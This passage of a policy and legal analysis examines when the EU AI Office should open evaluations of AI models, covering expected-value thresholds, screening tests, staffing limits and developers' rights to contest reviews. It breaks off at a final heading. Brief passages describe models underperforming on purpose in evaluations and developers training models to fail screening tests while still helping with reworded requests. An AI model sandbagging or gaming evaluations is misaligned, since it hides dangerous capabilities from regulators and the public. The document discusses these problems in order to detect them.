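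"Serious doubts" are enough for the Commission to open a merger inquiry but not to block the merger. Article 93 of the AI Act lets it demand mitigation on a "serious and substantiated concern", which sounds closer to serious doubts than to a finding that harm is probable. If courts read the phrase that way, the Commission could demand safeguards against a catastrophe it thinks unlikely. That would be sensible where the harm would be very large and the safeguard costs little. A recall would be harder to defend on that basis, and a developer facing one would probably cite the merger cases.

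A merger, however, is a single event, and companies usually cannot complete one that needs EU approval until the Commission clears it. The Commission can therefore take time to resolve doubts. The AI Office will often be considering a model that millions of people already use, and the developer may replace it before the evaluators finish, so their findings would apply to a version no longer on sale. The Commission can also prevent a merger by prohibiting it, but a decision against an open-weight model would not remove the copies people have already downloaded.

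### Inspections that go ahead unless someone stops them

The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention puts the burden on those who want to prevent an inspection. Any member state can request a "challenge inspection" of a site in another to resolve a question about compliance. The requesting state must explain the basis for its concern, but it does not have to prove a violation. The inspection goes ahead unless, within 12 hours, three quarters of the treaty's Executive Council vote against it because they consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty's scope.

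The Council has 41 members, so stopping an inspection takes 31 votes. The EU's scientific panel, by contrast, needs 31 votes to send an alert, which the AI Office can then close. If the AI Act worked like the Convention, an alert would open an evaluation unless 21 of the 27 member states voted to stop it.

The Chemical Weapons Convention sets a low standard for requesting a challenge inspection, but no state is publicly known to have requested one since the treaty came into force in 1997, even though members have openly accused one another of violations. A state whose request turned up nothing would be embarrassed, and its rival might demand an inspection in return. Regulators face similar but milder risks. However low the legal standard is, the AI Office may hesitate to evaluate a popular model on a hunch, because an expensive evaluation that finds nothing will make the next one harder to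 justify.

The comparison with chemical weapons inspections is weakest on what inspectors look for. Possessing a chemical weapon is itself a violation, so one discovery can establish both the danger and the breach, but a developer does not breach the AI Act just by possessing a model that can hack a power station. Nerve agents can also leave traces on a site after their removal, whereas a developer could copy a model elsewhere and delete it from a data centre in an afternoon. Fast access helps, but evaluators would also need a reliable way to confirm that the model they are testing is the one customers use.

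### Whether the AI Act should state an opening test

An explicit opening test could either limit the AI Office, by letting it open an evaluation only if it has a certain amount of evidence, or oblige it to open one when the evidence reaches that level, as EU and UK merger law do. IBA Health could challenge the refusal to investigate its rivals because the authority had a duty that the court could interpret. Nobody could bring the same challenge over an AI model, because the AI Office "may" evaluate one but never has to. Developers are more likely to want a limit, while groups that worry about AI risk are more likely to want a duty.

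The case for a limit is strongest for the systemic-risk ground, which sets no evidence threshold. A developer cannot tell from the text whether the Office has chosen its model because of the model's capabilities or because the company has been difficult. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), developers that do not sign the voluntary Code of Practice will likely face more requests for information and access. This may be justified, since the Office will know less about them, but it makes a company more likely to face testing if it declines to sign a voluntary code. Requiring suspicion about the model itself would prevent the code from becoming compulsory in practice.

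A stated test would also help the AI Board when the Office consults it, because it is hard to advise on whether the evidence is sufficient without knowing what the evidence has to show.

CCIA Europe argues for a more restrictive approach, in which access to a model should be a last resort after documents have proved insufficient, and testers should normally use the same kind of interface as customers. The last-resort condition fits the compliance ground, which already requires insufficient information, but not the systemic-risk ground, which requires no earlier request for documents. It would also be slow, since a developer could answer round after round of questions while the model stayed on sale.

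The best reason not to state a test for opening a review is that it can cause delay. The EPA won its case about gloves, but it still had to go to court over a standard as low as "may present". The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2005 that the agency had required testing for fewer than 200 of the roughly 62,000 chemicals on the market when it began its reviews in 1979. Critics called this circular, because the agency needed data about a chemical before it could demand data about it. In 2016, Congress amended the law to let the EPA order tests without a "may present" finding if it needs the results to evaluate a chemical's risk. An AI Office that had to prove suspicion before opening a review could spend months arguing over whether it had done so, and might have to start again when a new version of the model came out.

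Requiring suspicion would also make it harder to look for dangers that nobody yet suspects. The Act's preamble seems to leave room for such a search, since *Recital 162* says that the AI Office should be able to investigate possible infringements on its own initiative. But a "possible infringement" concerns conduct, and the recital does not settle how freely the Office can look for risks.

A test for opening an evaluation would do more harm than good, but a test for deep access would be worth having. Opening an evaluation places little burden on the developer if the AI Office uses the public version of the model. The burden grows when the Office asks for weights, source code or a version without safeguards. At that point, the law could require a more than theoretical basis for suspecting a particular risk. That standard should be low. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends very conservative reporting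 thresholds for her hypothetical US project while the science of evaluating models is still young, and the same reasoning applies here. If existing tests are poor at detecting dangerous capabilities, a regulator that has to wait for a convincing test result will often wait too long.

If the AI Office has grounds to suspect one version of a model, the rule should carry those grounds over to the next version unless the developer can point to a relevant difference. The EPA made a similar inference from chemicals with similar structures. The inference is weaker for AI because a small change in training can add or remove a capability, but the developer is best placed to show that this has happened.

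The Commission could probably add a standard for deep access without new legislation, by amending its own procedural rules, because Article 92 of the Act requires it to adopt rules on "the detailed arrangements and the conditions for the evaluations". Only the EU's legislators could impose a duty to open evaluations, since the Act leaves that choice to the AI Office.

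## Weighing missed reviews against needless ones

An authority deciding whether to open a review can err by leaving a dangerous model untested or by spending weeks testing a harmless one. A stricter standard for opening reviews makes the first mistake more common and the second less common. Rough estimates of how much harm each mistake does are enough to work out how strict the standard should be.

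### The opening threshold

Suppose an authority thinks there is a probability p that a model is dangerous. A full review costs C, including the developer's costs. If the model is dangerous, the review detects this with probability d, and the authority then restricts the model. The restriction avoids harm H but costs R, mainly because users lose a useful product, so the net gain is H − R. The authority gets that gain only if the model is dangerous and the review detects it. Opening a review is therefore worthwhile when

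p × d × (H − R) > C

which means that p must be higher than C ÷ (d × (H − R)). This assumes that a full review never condemns a harmless model and that a restriction prevents all the harm.

In an invented example, C is €5 million, H is €500 million, R is €200 million and d is 0.8. The threshold is 5 ÷ (0.8 × (500 − 200)), or about 2.1%, so the authority should open a review even if it is almost 98% sure that the model is harmless.

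If the authority could not review the model, it would have to choose between restricting it at once and doing nothing. A restriction costs 200 and avoids an expected harm of 500 × p, so it is worthwhile only if p is above 40%. The same costs therefore justify a low threshold for opening a review and a high one for restricting a model. The 40% threshold also applies after a review that leaves some doubt, because the authority then faces the same choice.

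In the example, an authority that can review first should restrict at once only if the probability is above 75%. At 50%, restricting at once has an expected gain of 50 million, while reviewing first has an expected gain of 115 million. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derived two thresholds for doctors facing a similar choice about when to test a patient. The doctor should withhold treatment below the lower threshold, treat without testing above the upper one, and test only in between. For the authority in the example, the two thresholds are 2.1% and 75%.

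The final bar does not have to be higher than the bar for opening a review. Kaplow (2013), in *Multistage Adjudication*, analysed when courts and agencies should let a case continue, and pointed out that the costs of earlier stages have already been spent when a case reaches the later ones, which can justify a more lenient rule there. Cheap remedies have a similar effect. Suppose an extra safety filter would cost 5 million and prevent all the harm, which is a generous assumption. The authority should then demand the filter whenever p is above 1%, and should not open a review that costs as much as the filter. Article 93 of the AI Act rules this out by requiring an evaluation first.

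### False alarms and harm that a restriction cannot stop

Kaplow also considers decisions about future conduct, such as whether to approve a merger or a drug. His condition for continuing includes the cost of prohibiting something harmless by mistake. If a review wrongly condemns a fraction f of harmless models, the condition for opening one becomes

p × d × (H − R) > C + (1 − p) × f × R

Even a few false alarms raise the threshold substantially. In the example, it rises from 2.1% to 6% if f is 5%, and to 9.6% if f is 10%. A more careful review can therefore justify a lower threshold even though it costs more. If the authority doubled its spending to 10 million per review and this cut false alarms from 5% to 1%, the threshold would fall from 6% to about 5%.

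The other assumption fails most clearly for open-weight models that people have already downloaded. If a restriction could prevent only half of the 500 million in harm, the net gain would be 50 million and the threshold would be 12.5%. If it could prevent less than 40%, the restriction would cost more than it saved, and the formula would never justify a review. A review could still be worthwhile, though, because it could warn hospitals or software companies to prepare, a benefit the formula leaves out.

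It also leaves out how developers respond. Kaplow notes that the prospect of a ban discourages companies from developing beneficial drugs as well as dangerous ones. The prospect of a review might similarly make a developer test more carefully or keep a useful model out of Europe. Without an estimate of either effect, it is hard to say whether to raise or lower the threshold.

### Adding a screening test

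Suppose that 5% of new frontier models are dangerous. That is already above 2.1%, so an authority with no other information should review all of them. A screening test could save it much of the work. Suppose the test flags 90% of dangerous models (its sensitivity) and clears 80% of harmless ones (its specificity). For every 100 models, the average results would be:

| | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
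|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 4.5 | 19 | 23.5 |
| Cleared | 0.5 | 76 | 76.5 |

A flagged model has about a 19% chance of being dangerous, compared with about 0.7% for a cleared one. The authority should review the flagged models and does not need to review the rest.

The authority reviews an expected 23.5 models, of which 19 are harmless. Those 19 reviews cost 95 million in total, less than a third of the 300 million cost of missing one dangerous model. Reviewing only the flagged models has an expected net gain of about 960 million, against 700 million for reviewing all 100. The authority could therefore pay up to about 2.6 million per model for the screening test and still do better than by reviewing every model.

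All this depends on the test catching most of the dangerous models. If its sensitivity falls to 50%, a model it clears still has about a 3.2% chance of being dangerous. That is above the threshold for opening a review, so a negative result is no longer enough to rule one out. In this example, the test needs a sensitivity of at least about 68% to help regulators decide which models not to review.

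Some researchers put a lot of trust in a failed test. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) cites the view that a model that fails a dangerous-capability test is probably safe, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. For example, a model that answers biology questions well may still be unable to help a non-expert make a weapon. Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026), in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, argue that failing a cheap test can be enough to rule out elevated risk. (Several of them work at the AI Office but wrote in a personal capacity.)

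Their argument works best for tests that are easier than the real task. In HonestCyberEval, one of their examples, testers show the model the sections of code where they have planted flaws. A model that cannot exploit a flaw when shown the right code probably could not find and exploit one unaided. But the authority can learn little from a low score if the model refused the task or underperformed on purpose, so it should close a file because of a low score only after testers have looked for signs of both.

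Higher stakes can make even a good screening test insufficient. If H is 2,000 million, the threshold for opening a review falls to about 0.35%. A model cleared by the 90% test still has a 0.7% chance of being dangerous, which is above that threshold, so the authority should review every model.

### What a real review takes

Because no evaluation under the AI Act is public yet, outsiders have no real cost figure to put into the formula. The time evaluations need is better documented. According to Charnock and colleagues, the Code of Practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most external evaluations. They say that evaluators given only one to three weeks can often find only obvious vulnerabilities and usually lack time to design new tests or repeat failed ones.

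A quick review may therefore be worse value than a full one. If the authority halved the cost to 2.5 million but the chance of detecting a danger fell from 80% to 30%, the opening threshold would rise to about 2.8%.

The cost also depends on the testing method. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes three main methods: automated tests, red-teaming by experts who try to get dangerous help from the model, and human uplift trials. LAB-Bench, an automated test, has more than 2,400 multiple-choice questions on biology research tasks. Automated tests cover a wide range and are easy to repeat, but they reproduce the back-and-forth of real misuse poorly. An uplift trial comes closer to real misuse by comparing people who have the model's help with similar people who do not. In a March 2026 trial, the comparison group of novices had only ordinary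 internet search.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that evaluators cannot find out whether an amateur could build a bioweapon by letting one try. They have to use stand-in tasks, so d stays below 1 however much the authority spends.

The EU law principle of proportionality limits how much the AI Office can ask for. An evaluation must suit its purpose, be no more burdensome than an equally effective alternative, and not impose a burden that clearly outweighs its benefit. Mougan and colleagues suggest starting with a cheap test such as HonestCyberEval and moving to more demanding ones if the result is inconclusive or worrying. The next step might be BountyBench, which is closer to how security experts work but requires testers to set up several systems. CyberGym covers more vulnerabilities and appears to be the most expensive of the three.

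They also suggest giving less weight to burdens that a company has brought on itself. For example, a developer that schedules its launch for next week would have little reason to complain that a three-week review is disruptive. They concede that nobody has a settled method for weighing the information an evaluation provides against the burden it imposes. The threshold formula does not solve that problem, but it requires the authority to state its assumptions.

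### More flagged models than evaluators

The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when its powers began, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama* gives the number as 37 and adds that the unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 to the end of 2025. Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis* reports that the AI Office as a whole has about 145 staff, that supervising the most powerful models will probably take more than 150 people, and that EU salaries make hiring slow. Eight think tanks asked the Commission in an open letter for 160 staff by 2030, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026).

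Suppose a review takes eight people 40 working days, including preparation and writing up, and the unit can spend half its time on reviews. If its 36 staff each work 220 days a year, it could complete about 12 reviews a year. The staffing figure is real, but the other inputs are guesses. If developers release 100 new models in that year, the screening test would flag 23 or 24 of them, and about half of those would get no review.

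The cost of a review then includes the expected gain from the review it displaces. If no other model is waiting, a model with a 3% chance of being dangerous is worth reviewing, because the expected gain is 7.2 million and the cost is 5 million. But reviewing a flagged model has an expected gain of about 46 million, so the unit should not spend time on the 3% model while flagged models are waiting. A staff shortage can therefore raise the practical threshold for opening a review from 2.1% to about 19%, roughly nine times as high, without any change in the law.

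A growing queue would be the clearest sign of this problem. The authority should publish how many models are waiting, how long they have waited and how many staff-days each completed review took. It should also distinguish files it closed because the risk was low from those it closed for lack of staff. Otherwise a developer could present the second kind as a finding of low risk.

AI Founders predicts that a team of 36 will enforce the rules selectively and mainly in response to complaints. That would be a bad way to allocate reviews, because the customers who can complain are badly placed to spot dangerous capabilities.

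### Harms that nobody can price

H is the least reliable number in the formula. Nobody knows what a model-assisted epidemic would cost, and some harms, such as mass manipulation of voters, have no obvious price.

An authority can partly avoid the problem by working out how large the harm would have to be to justify a review, and then judging only whether the real harm could be larger. With the other figures unchanged, a review is worthwhile if H is above about 233 million for a flagged model, or about 1.2 billion for a cleared one. It is much easier to agree that an epidemic could cost more than 1.2 billion than to agree on what it would cost.

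Calculating a break-even harm does not help when the possible harm is so large that every model qualifies for review. The authority then has to choose between models by comparing how likely each is to be dangerous and how much a review would reveal. The calculation also tends to leave out harms that have no price. If an authority keeps citing hacking losses and never mentions manipulation or fundamental rights, it may be opening reviews only for harms it can quantify. It should publish the break-even harm for each type of risk and explain why it thinks the real harm is larger or smaller.

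### Developers who train to the test

Once developers know which screening test determines whether they face a review, they have a reason to train their models to do badly on it. A model might learn to refuse the test's questions and similar ones, but still help with the same task when a user describes it differently. The test's sensitivity could then fall from 90% to 50% while the authority still treated a negative result as reassuring.

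This would at first look like an improvement in the authority's figures, because the test would flag fewer models. The warning signs would be incidents involving cleared models, or models that do much better on new tasks than on familiar ones of the same difficulty. The authority should therefore keep some tasks secret, replace them regularly, and publish the average gap between scores on new and familiar tasks.

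The regulator could also review a few cleared models at random, but a small sample can easily mislead. Ten random reviews have only about a 23% chance of finding a dangerous model if the screening test's sensitivity has fallen to 50%, and about a 5% chance if it is still 90%. Finding one dangerous model would be a good reason to distrust the test, but finding none in ten reviews would be weak evidence that it works.

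### Political pressure and headlines

Regulators face some pressure not to open reviews. Dagens PS quotes Michael McNamara, a member of the European Parliament, on the risk that the US administration will treat enforcement as an attack on American commercial interests. The administration had already reacted strongly when EU rules hit American technology companies, most recently over a fine for Google in July. In the other direction, Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that the Commission has been criticised for enforcing the Act too slowly and with too few resources.

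If political pressure were affecting decisions, similar evidence might lead to a review of a Chinese or European model but not an American one. Decisions might also stall during trade talks. At a dozen reviews a year, such a pattern would take a long time to become statistically convincing, so written reasons are more useful. For every qualified alert, and every other signal serious enough to reach a decision-maker, the AI Office should record what it decided, when and why. It could publish a version without trade secrets or dangerous details after, say, six months.

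Press coverage can distort a regulator's priorities even when no one is applying pressure. In the Dagens PS article, Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group, warns the Commission against putting all its enforcement resources into cybersecurity and loss of control. Her concern about breadth is reasonable, but a dramatic incident can also be good evidence. The July break-in at Hugging Face was a reason to raise the estimated probability that similar models are dangerous, but the amount of press coverage was not. A breakdown of reviews by type of risk, alongside the signals received for each, would help outsiders see whether the authority is responding to evidence or to press coverage.

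### Opening only after harm is public

In January 2026 the Commission opened a formal investigation into the social network X over its Grok AI tool, after manipulated sexual images appeared on the platform, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). It acted under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Starting with visible harm is normal in a case about what a platform has already spread. If the AI Office waited for visible harm before reviewing a model's dangerous capabilities, it would lose most of the benefit of testing.

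Under the formula, a restriction's benefit falls as more of the harm happens before the review. Suppose that 300 million of the 500 million in harm has happened before the authority opens a review. A restriction can then prevent at most 200 million, which is also what it costs, so it has no net benefit even if the authority is by then certain that the model is dangerous.

To detect this habit, outsiders need three dates for each case: when the authority received the first serious signal, when it opened the review, and when harm first became public. An authority that almost always opens reviews after the third date is investigating accidents. The early EU record is too short to judge. The AI Office sent its first formal requests after the summer's break-ins, but Mätzler notes that its powers had taken effect only three weeks earlier. It also asked about safety at companies that had not disclosed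 a break-in, which is mild evidence that it is not just reacting to news reports.

### What a good record would look like

A well-run authority would find nothing dangerous in most of its reviews. In the example with the 90% screening test, it would find a danger in about 15% of them. For a model at the threshold for opening a review, the chance would be only one in 60, but the review would still be justified.

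An authority that finds a danger in 60% of its reviews is probably opening far too few. Twenty reviews without a finding are harder to interpret, because the models could be safe, the authority could be choosing the wrong ones, or its reviews could be too shallow to find anything. To help distinguish these explanations, the authority could occasionally give its evaluators a model with a known dangerous capability and publish how often they find it.

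Politicians and journalists will be tempted to judge the authority by its success rate, which would encourage it to wait for near-certain cases. Before each year's reviews begin, the authority should publish the success rate it expects.

Outsiders cannot yet calculate even the simplest of these rates for the AI Office. According to Mondaq, the Commission has not published the names of the companies that received its first safety requests.

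## Whether the developer can contest the opening

A developer facing a formal review can dispute whether the rules cover its model, whether the authority had grounds to open the review, how the authority runs it, and what it finds. The AI Act sets out procedures for disputing a model's systemic-risk status and for answering the case for a fine, but no clear procedure for disputing the opening of a review. Being able to dispute the opening matters mainly where an authority can compel a review, because a developer can decline voluntary testing.

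### Disputing systemic-risk status

A developer can first object before any review opens. When its model passes the compute threshold, the developer has two weeks to notify the European Commission. Under the Commission's text of *Article 52*, it may use that notification to argue that the model should not be classified as having systemic risk. The arguments must be "sufficiently substantiated" and show that the model's specific characteristics make it an exception.

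The developer must prove that its model lacks systemic risk. If it fails, the Commission rejects its arguments and the model keeps its systemic-risk classification. Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission's answer. The extra duties presumably apply while the developer waits, since the Act presumes high-impact capabilities from the compute figure alone.

The Commission expects developers to notify it in the planning phase, so a company may have to describe the characteristics of a model it hasn't trained yet. The company can explain what data it will use, but it will not have test scores. Article 52 does not provide for a second set of arguments once it has them.

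The EU's Digital Markets Act uses very similar wording to let large platforms rebut their "gatekeeper" status. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, tried this and failed, and the EU's General Court dismissed its challenge in July 2024. But the court ruled on the substance of the case, which suggests that a developer could also challenge the rejection of a rebuttal in court.

Article 52 also provides for a later reassessment, but only for models that the Commission has designated using the criteria in an annex to the Act. The developer must wait six months after the designation and give "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since. The Commission must consider the request but does not have to reassess the model. If it reassesses the model and keeps the designation, the developer must wait another six months before asking again. If a model is in the class because of its training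 compute and the developer's rebuttal failed, the developer has no right under the text to request this reassessment.

A developer that successfully argued its model was an exception could still face an evaluation. The systemic-risk ground would no longer apply, but the compliance ground covers any general-purpose model. The company whose model completed seven of ten steps in a simulated network attack would also find it hard to win that argument.

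### Hearing rights before an access decision

In the European Commission's text of Article 92, the AI Office "may" hold a structured dialogue before the Commission requests access to a model, so the developer has no right to one. A developer could use the dialogue to argue that an evaluation is unnecessary, but the AI Office would not have to respond.

Article 94 might give the developer a firmer right. *Article 94*, as published by Mishcon de Reya, applies Article 18 of the EU's 2019 market surveillance regulation to model developers "mutatis mutandis", meaning with the necessary changes. National authorities use that regulation to police products such as toys and machinery. Article 18 (EUR-Lex, 2024) requires an authority to give a company at least 10 working days to comment before it takes any "measure, decision or order". In an urgent case the authority can act first, but it must then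 hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review its action.

Neither text says whether this covers a decision that demands access to a model.

There is a good case that Article 18 covers an access request. The Commission's procedural rules call the request a "decision", and a developer that ignores it risks a fine. Article 18 refers to "any" decision under EU product legislation, not only those that restrict a product. It clearly covers an order to put a warning label on a product, and handing over a model's weights could do a company far more damage than a label. The Act also provides a separate right to a hearing before a fine, so Article 94 must have been meant for something else.

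The case against relies on how the market surveillance regulation is organised. Article 14 lists investigative powers, including inspecting premises without notice and buying samples under a false identity. Article 16, headed "Market surveillance measures", covers corrective action such as recalls. If Article 18 applied to every investigative step, an authority would have to give 10 working days' notice of an unannounced inspection. The exception for urgency would not solve this, because an inspection can depend on surprise without being urgent. Article 94 would still have a purpose on this narrower reading, since it would give developers a hearing before the Commission asks them to restrict or withdraw a model.

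EU case law supports the narrower reading too. In *National Panasonic* (1980), the Court of Justice held that the Commission did not have to hear a company before ordering a competition inspection, because the inspection only gathered information.

The argument about surprise inspections is weaker than it looks, though, because an access decision sets a deadline, so the Commission has already given up surprise when it sends one. The narrower reading is probably still slightly stronger, mainly because of the case law, but by relying on it the Commission would unnecessarily risk having a court annul the access decision. Ten working days is a short delay to avoid that risk, and the Commission could still use the exception in an emergency.

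On either reading, the developer gets no hearing before the AI Office opens an evaluation, because opening one does not require the developer to do anything.

Article 94 almost certainly covers interim measures, since keeping a model off the market is corrective action under any interpretation. CCIA Europe asked for developers to have a right to be heard on interim measures, and developers may already have that right. But regulators can impose these measures only in urgent cases, so the hearing would often come afterwards.

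### Objecting to the experts and the timetable

If the Commission appoints outside experts, the developer can send "reasoned observations" arguing that the experts lack qualities the Act requires, such as independence. Under Article 3 of the European Commission's procedural rules, the Commission may end an appointment if the observations "manifestly and unequivocally prove" this. The Commission needs only a serious and substantiated concern to demand changes to a model, so a developer needs much firmer evidence to remove an expert than the Commission needs to act on that expert's results.

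(The rules also contain a drafting mistake. The clause on ending an appointment refers to observations under paragraph 4, which is about confidentiality, when the right to make them is in paragraph 5. A court would probably correct for this.)

The Commission can also end an appointment if a material change in circumstances puts the expert's independence in "serious doubt", which is an easier test to meet. If an evaluator accepts a contract from a rival developer halfway through the work, the company would do better to point out the change than to try to prove bias.

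The developer's observations concern experts whom the Commission has already appointed. The rules do not require the Commission to propose names beforehand or to pause the tests while it considers an objection. A developer that fears an expert will take its secrets to a competitor may therefore have to give that expert access before the Commission answers its objection.

A developer can also ask for more time. It must ask before the deadline and give reasons, and the Commission considers whether the extension would harm the investigation.

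### Replying to the findings

The developer gets no access to the Commission's file until it receives preliminary findings, the provisional case for a fine. It can then ask for the documents that the findings mention, with confidential parts removed. Only outside lawyers, economists and technical experts whom the developer has hired and named in advance can see the full file. They must not share what they read with the developer, so its own engineers may be unable to check a competitor's document for errors they would recognise.

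The right of access does not cover the internal documents and correspondence of the scientific panel or the AI Board. A developer might therefore never read the qualified alert that led to its case, which would make it hard to argue that the panel had misunderstood the model.

The developer has at least 21 days to reply to the preliminary findings, in at most 50 pages. The page limit is generous, since 50 pages of up to 4,700 characters each can hold very roughly 35,000 to 40,000 words, and annexes that only provide evidence do not count. The deadline is the more serious constraint, particularly if the developer wants to repeat the Commission's tests. The Commission does not have to consider anything that arrives late.

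These rights apply only to fines. If the Commission wants a developer to withdraw its model, Article 93 in the Commission's text provides only for an optional dialogue. The developer would have to rely on Article 94 for 10 working days to respond, and in an urgent case those days could come after the withdrawal. Developers should have stronger rights against a withdrawal than against a fine, since losing the whole European market could cost a company far more than a small fine.

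A developer can ask the Court of Justice of the European Union to review a fine. Under Article 101 in the European Commission's text, the court has "unlimited jurisdiction" and may cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

### What the EU courts will review

A company can ask the EU courts to annul a Commission act that has binding legal effects on the company. Opening an investigation usually has no such effects. The leading case on this point is *IBM/Commission, Case 60/81* (Court of Justice, 1981). The deadline for bringing an action is two months, plus 10 days for distance.

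After complaints from IBM's competitors, the Commission investigated whether the company was abusing a dominant position in the supply of central processing units and basic software for two of its computer series. In December 1980 it told IBM that it had opened formal proceedings and sent a statement of objections setting out its case. IBM asked the court to annul both the decision to open proceedings and the statement. It argued that the statement was unclear, that the commissioners had not taken the decision together, and that most of the conduct had happened outside Europe.

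The court dismissed the action without considering any of this. It held that in a procedure with several stages, a company can normally challenge only the act that definitively sets out the Commission's position. IBM pointed out that the opening had interrupted the limitation period and forced it to prepare a defence. The court called these the ordinary effects of a procedural step. It said IBM might learn from the statement of objections that it faced a real risk of a fine, but that this was a consequence "of fact" and not of law.

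The court also worried that if it ruled on the opening, it might have to decide questions on which the Commission had not yet taken a position. IBM could raise every defect later, in a challenge to the final decision.

The court left open the possibility of early review in exceptional circumstances, where a measure lacked "even the appearance of legality". It thought IBM's complaints fell far short of that standard.

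Under *IBM*, a developer almost certainly cannot bring a separate challenge to the opening of fine proceedings under the AI Act. The same reasoning applies even more strongly to the opening of an evaluation, which does not require the developer to prepare a defence. The developer would also have to wait until the final decision to challenge limits on file access. In *Cimenteries CBR SA and others v Commission of the European Communities* (Court of First Instance, 1992), the lower EU court treated a refusal to give access to the entire file as a preparatory step that companies could contest only when challenging the final decision.

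Some decisions to open an investigation have immediate legal effects. In *Italy v Commission* (C-400/99), the Commission had opened a state-aid investigation into Italian government payments to the Tirrenia group of ferry companies. It classed the payments as new aid, which governments may not pay until the Commission approves it, so Italy had to suspend them when the investigation opened. In 2001 the Court of Justice allowed Italy to challenge the opening decision without waiting for the final one.

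An AI Act evaluation does not oblige the developer to suspend anything. *Italy v Commission* suggests that developers could challenge the opening itself if legislators required them to stop selling a model as soon as an evaluation opened. Such a requirement could therefore lead to more litigation at the start of each case.

### Binding demands for information

Companies can also challenge binding demands during an investigation. In *HeidelbergCement v Commission* (Court of Justice, 2016), the Commission suspected cement producers of dividing up markets and coordinating prices. In March 2011 it ordered HeidelbergCement to answer a 94-page questionnaire about transactions in 12 member states over 10 years. The company had 12 weeks to answer most of the questions. It asked for 18 more weeks, and the Commission refused within five days.

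The Court of Justice annulled the order because the Commission's explanation was too vague for the company to check whether the information was necessary, or for a court to review the order. The Commission had to indicate clearly which suspicions it was investigating, but it did not have to reveal all its evidence or give a precise legal analysis. Clifford Chance's *EC competition law requests for information after the CJEU's Cement judgments* (2016) points out that the Court of Justice did not directly criticise the burden of the questionnaire.

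HeidelbergCement won nearly five years after the order. By then the Commission had closed the investigation without a decision against any of the companies, according to White & Case's *Highest EU court strikes down vague and ambiguous information requests*. A court challenge does not suspend a Commission decision unless the court orders it to, so HeidelbergCement had no general right to withhold its answers while it waited. An AI developer would probably have replaced its model several times in five years.

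### What follows for access decisions

No EU court appears to have ruled on a challenge to an access decision under the AI Act, so what follows is inference from other areas of law.

A developer can very likely challenge an access decision separately, because the decision orders it to do something by a deadline and a refusal can lead to a fine even if the model turns out to be harmless. The closest comparison may be an inspection, where officials also examine things a company would rather keep private. In *Dow Benelux NV v Commission of the European Communities* (Court of Justice, 1989), Dow sought to annul a decision ordering a competition inspection. The court considered Dow's arguments but rejected them. Competition Policy International (2016) reports that *HeidelbergCement* extended limits from the inspection cases to demands for information, so courts are more likely to extend them to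 demands for model access.

The systemic-risk ground has no opening test, but the duty to state an access decision's purpose and reasons might also partly serve as one. Under the approach in *HeidelbergCement*, "we are investigating systemic risks" would probably be too vague to justify a demand for the weights, but "we are investigating whether the model can break into a defended network when its refusals are removed" would probably be specific enough. The Commission would have to explain what it was looking for clearly enough for a court to judge whether the access suited the purpose, but it would not have to prove the risk.

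A developer might also be able to challenge the opening indirectly. The Court of Justice said in *IBM* that a company can rely on defects in preparatory steps when it challenges the act they led to. If the AI Office did not consult the Board before opening an evaluation, the developer could probably raise that in a challenge to the access decision. If the Office tests only the public version of the model, there is no access decision, and the developer would have to wait until it could challenge a requested measure or a fine.

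| Act under the AI Act | Can the developer challenge it separately? | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Request for information about a model | Probably | Inference from *HeidelbergCement*, since refusing can lead to a fine |
| Opening of an evaluation | Almost certainly not | Inference from *IBM* |
| Access decision | Very likely | Inference from *HeidelbergCement* and the inspection cases |
| Opening of proceedings for a fine | Almost certainly not | Inference from *IBM*, which concerned a very similar step |
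| Request to mitigate a risk or withdraw a model | Probably | Inference, since failing to comply can lead to a fine |
| Fine | Yes | Article 101 |

The courts look at the legal effects of an act, and the form the Commission gives it is in principle irrelevant. So the name "Simple request for information", which the AI Office used in August 2026, should not decide whether a developer can challenge a request.

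A developer could instead refuse access and contest the resulting fine. This would protect its secrets in the meantime, but a company with annual turnover of €20 billion could owe up to €600 million if it lost.

### Contesting an FTC case

US courts also make companies wait, though American companies have one quick way to object to a demand for information.

In *FTC v. Standard Oil Co. of California*, the Supreme Court ruled in 1980 that Standard Oil could not yet challenge a Federal Trade Commission complaint in court, because issuing a complaint was not a final action. The FTC had issued the complaint against eight oil companies in 1973, during petrol shortages. Standard Oil said that the agency had no real reason to believe it had broken the law and had acted under political pressure. The Court held that the expense and disruption of defending itself did not entitle the company to early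 review. The FTC dropped the case in 1981, so the company never got a court ruling on whether the agency should have started it.

The Court of Justice took a similar position in *IBM* less than a year later. An AI developer that thought the FTC had issued a complaint for political reasons would probably have to fight the case before it could contest the opening.

A developer that receives a civil investigative demand from the FTC can petition the agency to limit or quash it, normally within 20 days. The petition pauses the deadline for the parts that the developer contests, and the agency's rules call for a decision within 40 days. The FTC's own commissioners decide the petition. If they refuse it, the developer can still withhold the documents until the FTC asks a court to enforce the demand. The court would apply the test from *Morton Salt*, which is lenient toward the agency.

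Petitions to quash generally go on the public record. A developer that wants to keep an inquiry quiet may therefore prefer to negotiate with FTC staff, even if it thinks the demand is too broad.

*Axon Enterprise v. FTC* (2023) created an exception for challenges to the agency's structure. Axon was fighting an FTC case over its purchase of a competitor. It argued that the FTC's in-house judges were unconstitutionally protected from dismissal, and that the agency should not act as both prosecutor and judge. The Supreme Court allowed Axon to take these arguments straight to a federal court. The Court reasoned that if the proceeding itself was illegitimate, a ruling after it ended would come too late to prevent the harm.

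The Court did not decide whether Axon's constitutional claims were correct, and it left *Standard Oil* in place. A developer could use *Axon* to argue that the FTC has no lawful power to run such a case, but not that the FTC had too little evidence to open it. IBM made a roughly similar argument, that the procedure against it was unlawful from the start, but the European court did not accept that this justified immediate review.

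### The case for an early challenge

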